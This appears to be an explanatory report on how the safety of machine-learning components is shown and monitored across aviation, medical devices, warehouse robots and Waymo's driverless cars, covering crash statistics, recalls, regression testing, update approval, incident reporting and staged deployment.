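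The cap excludes the functions that are hardest to show safe by testing. Major failures are usually limited to one per 100,000 flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that limit, and a developer might reach that total with recorded flights and simulation. The limit for catastrophic failures would require 3 billion hours without a failure.

A level C component could still be used in a more dangerous function. Under existing guidance for aircraft systems, engineers can assign a lower level to one component if an independent component with a higher level backs it up. For example, a network could help detect obstacles while a conventional system provides the main protection. This again depends on showing that the two are independent.

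SAE International and EUROCAE justify these limits as a cautious, incremental approach to a new technology. They also leave human factors and information security out of the first edition. EUROCAE expects an analysis by June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require, so any standard for it will come after that.

### Medical devices and the doctor's judgement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed more than a thousand AI-enabled medical devices onto the market. Most analyse images or other measurements, and few control a moving machine. In a 2024 review in npj Digital Medicine, Audrey Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. The FDA recognised only two of them as using machine learning. About 86% of the 49 were at the lowest of five levels of autonomy, where the robot assists and the surgeon stays in control.

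Most AI devices and surgical robots reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. The FDA can also approve in advance a plan for certain later changes to a device.

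Comparing each device with an earlier one saves a lot of testing, but small losses can accumulate. Suppose each new device misses 5% more cases than its predecessor, a difference too small for a typical study to detect. After ten generations, the newest device would miss 63% more cases than the original.

The typical study is small. In a 2021 Nature Medicine paper, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which run the device on stored data from past patients. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, in which researchers follow the device's use on new patients. Where the makers gave the number of patients, the median was 300. If 100 of those patients had the disease and the device missed none in the study, it could still miss up to 3% of cases in later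 use.

Medicine can accept such evidence partly because a doctor makes the final decision. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of tumours, and so does the software. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. But if the radiologist trusts the software and overlooks half of the tumours it misses, they miss 5%. A study on stored images cannot show which will happen, because no doctor is using the software to treat a patient. The National Academies note that relying on the practitioner is generally inconsistent with practice in other safety-critical fields, where makers should show that a safety system complies without human intervention before it goes into use.

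Performance may also fall when a system moves to a different hospital. The National Academies describe this as a frequent problem for imaging systems that are trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

Recalls give some indication of what these studies miss. A 2025 analysis in JAMA Health Forum covered 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them in a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls, although this does not prove that validation would have prevented them. A recall does not mean that a device harmed anyone.

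### Similar networks under different rules

Some differences between sectors come from the machines. The warehouse robot can fall back on a simple stop, but an aircraft in flight and a humanoid cannot. A radiologist has time to review a network's output, but nobody can check a robot's ten images a second.

The networks are often alike, however. A network that outlines tumours can have nearly the same design as one that finds pickers, and engineers train both on labelled images. Yet the FDA may clear the tumour network after a study of 300 patients, while European aviation has no finished standard for approving such a network.

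Much of that difference comes from how much people in each sector would lose by waiting. Conventional aircraft systems are already very safe, so passengers lose little while a committee spends seven years on a standard. A patient may lose a great deal if software that could have detected their stroke arrives late. Patients also stand to gain from the device that puts them at risk, while warehouse pickers take on risk mainly for their employer's benefit.

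The requirements also depend on the regulator. Missy Cummings and David Britton compared the FAA, the FDA and NHTSA in a 2020 book chapter on safety-critical autonomous systems. The FAA gets involved early, NHTSA relies on manufacturers to certify their own products, and the FDA falls in between, with a review before sale. These approaches are older than modern neural networks, and each agency has fitted learned components into its existing process.

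The National Academies committee wants every sector to move towards demonstrating safety before broad use. It suggests borrowing the institutional review board from medicine, where this panel must approve research on people before it starts. A similar panel could examine a company's plan before the company put a learned safety component among the public. In medicine, though, the board reviews a trial only if someone proposes one, and the makers of nearly all the AI devices in Wu and colleagues' sample had reported no prospective study.

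## What happens to the evidence once the robot is in use?

A robot's record in use is the best check on the evidence its maker assembled before release. Waymo's driverless cars have the longest such record. The company publishes its mileage, the US government collects its crash reports, and outside researchers have studied both. Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases a new configuration of its driving system, so its record is also a check on that method.

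### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
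| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash in which any airbag inflates | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events, and that the figures for human drivers are exact. Even at the cautious end of each interval, the cars had less than a quarter of the expected crashes.

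The reduction is much smaller for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The company gives no separate figure for deaths because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

### The choice of human drivers

The result depends on which human drivers Waymo uses as its benchmark. The company uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The benchmark rate varies greatly by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

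Waymo also raises the crash figure for human drivers to account for crashes that people don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of IIHS, the insurers' research body, took a different approach to the reporting problem in *Rise of the machines*. They read the description of each crash that companies had reported to the government and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, from 2021 to 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had (95% interval 60% to 75%). The judgements are subjective, but the study is independent of Waymo and reaches a similar conclusion.

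The results for individual cities and crash types are less certain. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on only two crashes. Three crashes involved cyclists, a count consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there. They counted the whole urban area and made no correction for unreported crashes, whereas Waymo gives extra weight to the busiest districts. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be about 47% below the human rate instead of 90%, although the two sources count injuries slightly differently. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the size of the advantage is much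 less certain than a narrow confidence interval suggests.

Empty cars also affect the comparison. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes and do not depend on who is in the Waymo.

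Both studies compare self-driving cars with the average for human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe", and Waymo says the comparison is not meant to establish what is safe enough. Before release, Waymo also compares its system with an attentive, unimpaired driver, but it cannot do this with crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

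### School buses, construction zones and fire engines

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after news reports that a Waymo had driven around one. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that officials in Austin had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo finished updating their software on 17 November.

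The problem continued after the update. Austin's school district reported another case on 1 December, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents there from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* (2026) states that most of the incidents in the first investigation happened after the update. Most of that investigation's thirteen months also came after the update, so this does not prove the update was useless. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

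The construction-zone failures came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a mistake that one bad human driver might make can occur in many cars on the same day.

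NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The first is a typical failure of learned perception, and the second is a planning fault that may or may not involve a learned component. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall entry, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The entry includes no results from after that date, so it is not evidence that the fix works.

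Driverless cars have also got in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Department of Transportation told developers in July 2026 to solve this. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move a robotaxi. The department made a general appeal to the industry and did not announce a recall, so it did not specify a defect, number of vehicles or remedy that anyone could check later.

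### A good average and a repeated failure

Waymo's crash comparison leaves out nearly all of these events, so its good average and the repeated failures can both be real. Passing a school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. The construction zones were on freeways, which the comparison excludes. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance may harm a patient several streets away, but that harm will not appear in a crash report.

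The average is evidence that Waymo's checks before release worked well for the dangers that cause most crashes. The school bus cases are evidence of a gap in those checks, even though the situation was easy to foresee. American learner drivers study the rule on school buses, and anyone listing scenarios for a robotaxi would probably include it.

A team can test the right scenario and still miss a fault if it runs too few tests. Suppose a car illegally passes one stopped bus in 1,000. It has a 90% chance of completing 100 staged tests without a mistake. If the fleet then meets 500 stopped buses a day, one of its cars will pass a bus illegally every other day on average. A hundred clean runs after a software update would also not show whether the fault was gone or had only become ten times rarer.

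The average can also hide a bad update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because smaller samples would make the comparison less precise. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes and the fleet drove 5 million miles with it. That would add three or four crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. To show that a new version is safe, Waymo relies on its safety case and pre-release tests rather than this comparison.

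### When the average improves and one scenario gets worse

After changing a program, engineers repeat its old tests to check that everything still works, which is called regression testing. With ordinary code, they can often limit these tests to the parts that the change could affect. An engineer who repairs the warehouse robot's reversing lights can show that the braking code has not changed.

After retraining a learned component, engineers have to run every test again, because the old results describe the old network. For example, retraining a person detector on people crouching can also change its response to people standing.

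Suppose the developers keep 10,000 recorded encounters for comparing versions of the detector, deliberately chosen to be harder than a normal day's work. They retrain the detector mainly to improve its results with people crouching in dim light, then compare how often the old and new versions react too late in the recorded encounters.

| Encounter | Number | Old version late | New version late |
|---|---|---|---|
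| Standing or walking | 8,000 | 40 | 16 |
| Bending | 1,000 | 20 | 12 |
| Crouching in dim light | 300 | 54 | 3 |
| Pushing a trolley | 700 | 7 | 28 |
| All | 10,000 | 121 | 59 |

The new version fails half as often overall and has nearly solved the crouching problem. But it fails four times as often with people pushing trolleys. If the developers looked only at the bottom row, they would release it.

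They can check whether the change is due to chance by comparing the two versions on each recording. Suppose that, of the 700 trolley encounters, the new version fails in 25 that the old version handled in time, and succeeds in 4 where the old version failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 29 differences would be equally likely to favor either version. The probability that 25 or more would favor the old version would be about 1 in 19,000.

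How much this matters depends on the customer. At a site where 55% of people are standing or walking, 4% bending, 1% crouching in dim light and 40% pushing trolleys, the old version would be late in 0.9% of encounters as difficult as these and the new one in 1.8%. The update would therefore double failures at that site, although it halves them in the test. The engineers could add trolley images and retrain again, or install the new version only at sites without trolleys.

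A rule that no scenario may get worse is hard to apply. With 200 scenarios and a 5% significance test for each, about ten will seem to have got worse by chance. Small groups of recordings can also hide real faults. If the recordings included only 20 trolley encounters, a detector that is late in 4% of such encounters would have a 44% chance of being on time in all 20. A team that retrains every few weeks and adjusts the detector until it passes gradually tunes it to the recordings, so the team needs a supply of new ones.

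The evidence can stop applying even if nobody changes the detector, because operating conditions can drift away from those the network learned from. Hodge and colleagues list examples, such as a camera whose images become blurred or a mounting that wears and vibrates more. They argue that the safety case has to cover the system's whole life. It should include an update strategy that specifies what to do immediately when a monitor raises an alarm, how to judge the alarm's importance and how to correct the cause.

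### Approving changes in advance

If every retrained version needed a full new approval, makers would update rarely and known faults would stay in use longer. The FDA addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. Congress authorized these plans in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

A maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, their benefits and risks, and the method for making and testing each one. The method covers the new data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the method. Any other significant change still needs a review.

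For the warehouse robot, such a plan might allow the same network design to be retrained on images from new sites. It might require that the new version perform no worse than the old one, within a stated margin, in every group of recorded encounters. The version that got worse with trolleys would then fail, if the plan listed trolleys as a group. The regulator approves the test in advance, so no one at the agency will check an update for faults that the test doesn't cover before it is released.

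The law also limits one kind of slow decline. When another maker seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, it must use the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan.

For cars, most countries that use type approval apply UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates. A maker needs a certificate for its update management system, which an authority must renew at least every three years. The maker has to determine whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the maker must go back to the authority before installing it. The maker also has to keep records of which software each vehicle runs and make sure a failed update leaves the vehicle safe.

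The difficult step is deciding what an update affects. The maker can work this out from the design if it changes the radio, but can do so only by testing if it retrains a detector, so the regulation works as well as the maker's regression tests.

In the United States, a manufacturer can update its cars without prior approval. Waymo finished installing its school-bus update 23 days before it filed the recall. Manufacturers can therefore repair cars quickly, but NHTSA may learn whether a repair works only from how the cars perform on the road afterward.

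### What makers have to report

Under a standing order from 2021, companies must tell NHTSA about crashes in which an automated driving system was operating at the time or within the 30 seconds before. Under the current terms, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Companies report less serious crashes with property damage monthly. The agency expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes with automated driving systems.

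These reports can start an investigation quickly. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in January 2026, the company's mandatory report prompted NHTSA to act, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). By contrast, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. No rule required Waymo to report passing a stopped bus without a crash, so the agency depended on bystanders to record it.

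The order doesn't require companies to report mileage either, and without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate. This is why Teoh and colleagues could study only Waymo. They also had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents by hand, and some companies had blacked out entire crash descriptions. They consider this manual method unsustainable as fleets grow, and want companies to report monthly mileage for each location. The new UN rules for automated driving go further than the American order because they also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service.

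### Warnings before a crash

The warehouse robot's target allows one dangerous failure in ten years across a fleet of fifty, so engineers who counted only crashes could miss a bad update for a long time. They also need to track a more common event that becomes more frequent as the danger grows.

Safety engineers call measures such as the rate of close stops leading indicators, and counts of actual harm lagging indicators. Suppose the robot stops with less than 15 centimetres to spare in one encounter out of 20,000. The fleet has 2 million encounters a year, so this happens about twice a week. If an update doubles the rate, the engineers will see about 16 close stops in four weeks instead of 8. If the rate had not changed, the probability of seeing 16 or more would be below 1%.

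For cars, two common indicators concern the vehicle ahead. Distance headway is the gap between the two. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing:

time to collision = gap ÷ (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 15, its headway is 30 metres and its time to collision is 6 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 20, the time to collision is infinite, even with a gap of only 5 metres.

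In October 2026 the European Commission presented results for both indicators to the UN group on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the researchers used SHRP2, a collection of recordings of everyday human driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. They scored how well each indicator separated crashes from normal driving using the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. If someone picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the crash will have the more dangerous headway about 88% of the time.

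That score is good enough to follow a trend but not to judge single events. An indicator with a score like this might flag 80% of crashes and 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, a million stretches would produce 80 correct flags and about 200,000 false ones. Another limitation is that the recordings are of human drivers. An automated car may keep a longer gap than most drivers and still fail in ways unrelated to the gap.

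Another weakness is that a robot that calculates its indicators from its own perception cannot count events it fails to perceive. If the warehouse robot's detector never finds a kneeling picker, the robot logs no close stop. The engineers could check for such misses by counting the times the laser scanner stopped the robot for something the detector had not reported. For a robotaxi, the equivalent would be to count events that the crash figures leave out, such as the times it passed a stopped school bus or the minutes it kept a fire engine waiting.

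### Releasing the robot in stages

Testing cannot settle everything beforehand, so a maker can release a few robots in an easy setting and add more as evidence accumulates. Waymo grew roughly this way. Teoh and colleagues cite figures showing that its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. San Francisco followed with 70,000 miles in 2022, and Los Angeles with 140,000 in 2023. The cars did not use freeways without a driver until after 2024.

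The 3 ÷ n rule suggests how fast to grow. If the failure rate is at the rule's upper limit after n clean encounters, the next m encounters will bring on average:

3 × m ÷ n failures

Suppose five warehouse robots work for a year and have 200,000 encounters without a failure. If the maker then runs fifty robots for a year, it cannot rule out, from that record, a rate that would cause 30 failures. If it runs only ten, that rate would cause 6 failures. The maker can reduce the harm further by running the first robots at half speed or with a supervisor nearby.

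The formula applies only if the next stage resembles the last. Waymo learned little about freeway construction zones from years of driving on city streets, and the failures appeared when its cars began to use freeways. Each extension of the operating domain needs to start with a small deployment.

A maker also has to be willing to restrict where and when its robots operate after it finds a fault. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. It had no permanent remedy yet, but according to NHTSA it had already tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April. It also stopped driving on freeways while it worked on the construction-zone fault. The remedy in the school-bus recall was a software update, and the cars continued to pass buses afterwards.

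The main objection to staged release is that it makes the public part of the test without their consent, including children crossing in front of a school bus. In a drug trial, by contrast, patients agree to take part and can withdraw, and an ethics board has approved the trial. The company chooses the pace of the release and earns the fares, while people on the street carry part of the risk.

Waymo replies that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. It cites a RAND study that modelled early and late introduction of automated cars and found that early introduction prevented more harm, even with cars only slightly better than human drivers. The crash record supports this argument. If Waymo's benchmark is roughly right, several hundred people or more have avoided injury because the company didn't wait for perfect cars.

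But nobody had that record when the first cars went into service, so it cannot justify the decision to release them as evidence available at the time could. The argument also compares having driverless cars with having none, which is often not the actual choice. Once Waymo knew about the school buses, it could have kept its cars off bus routes when children travel and still prevented nearly all the same crashes.
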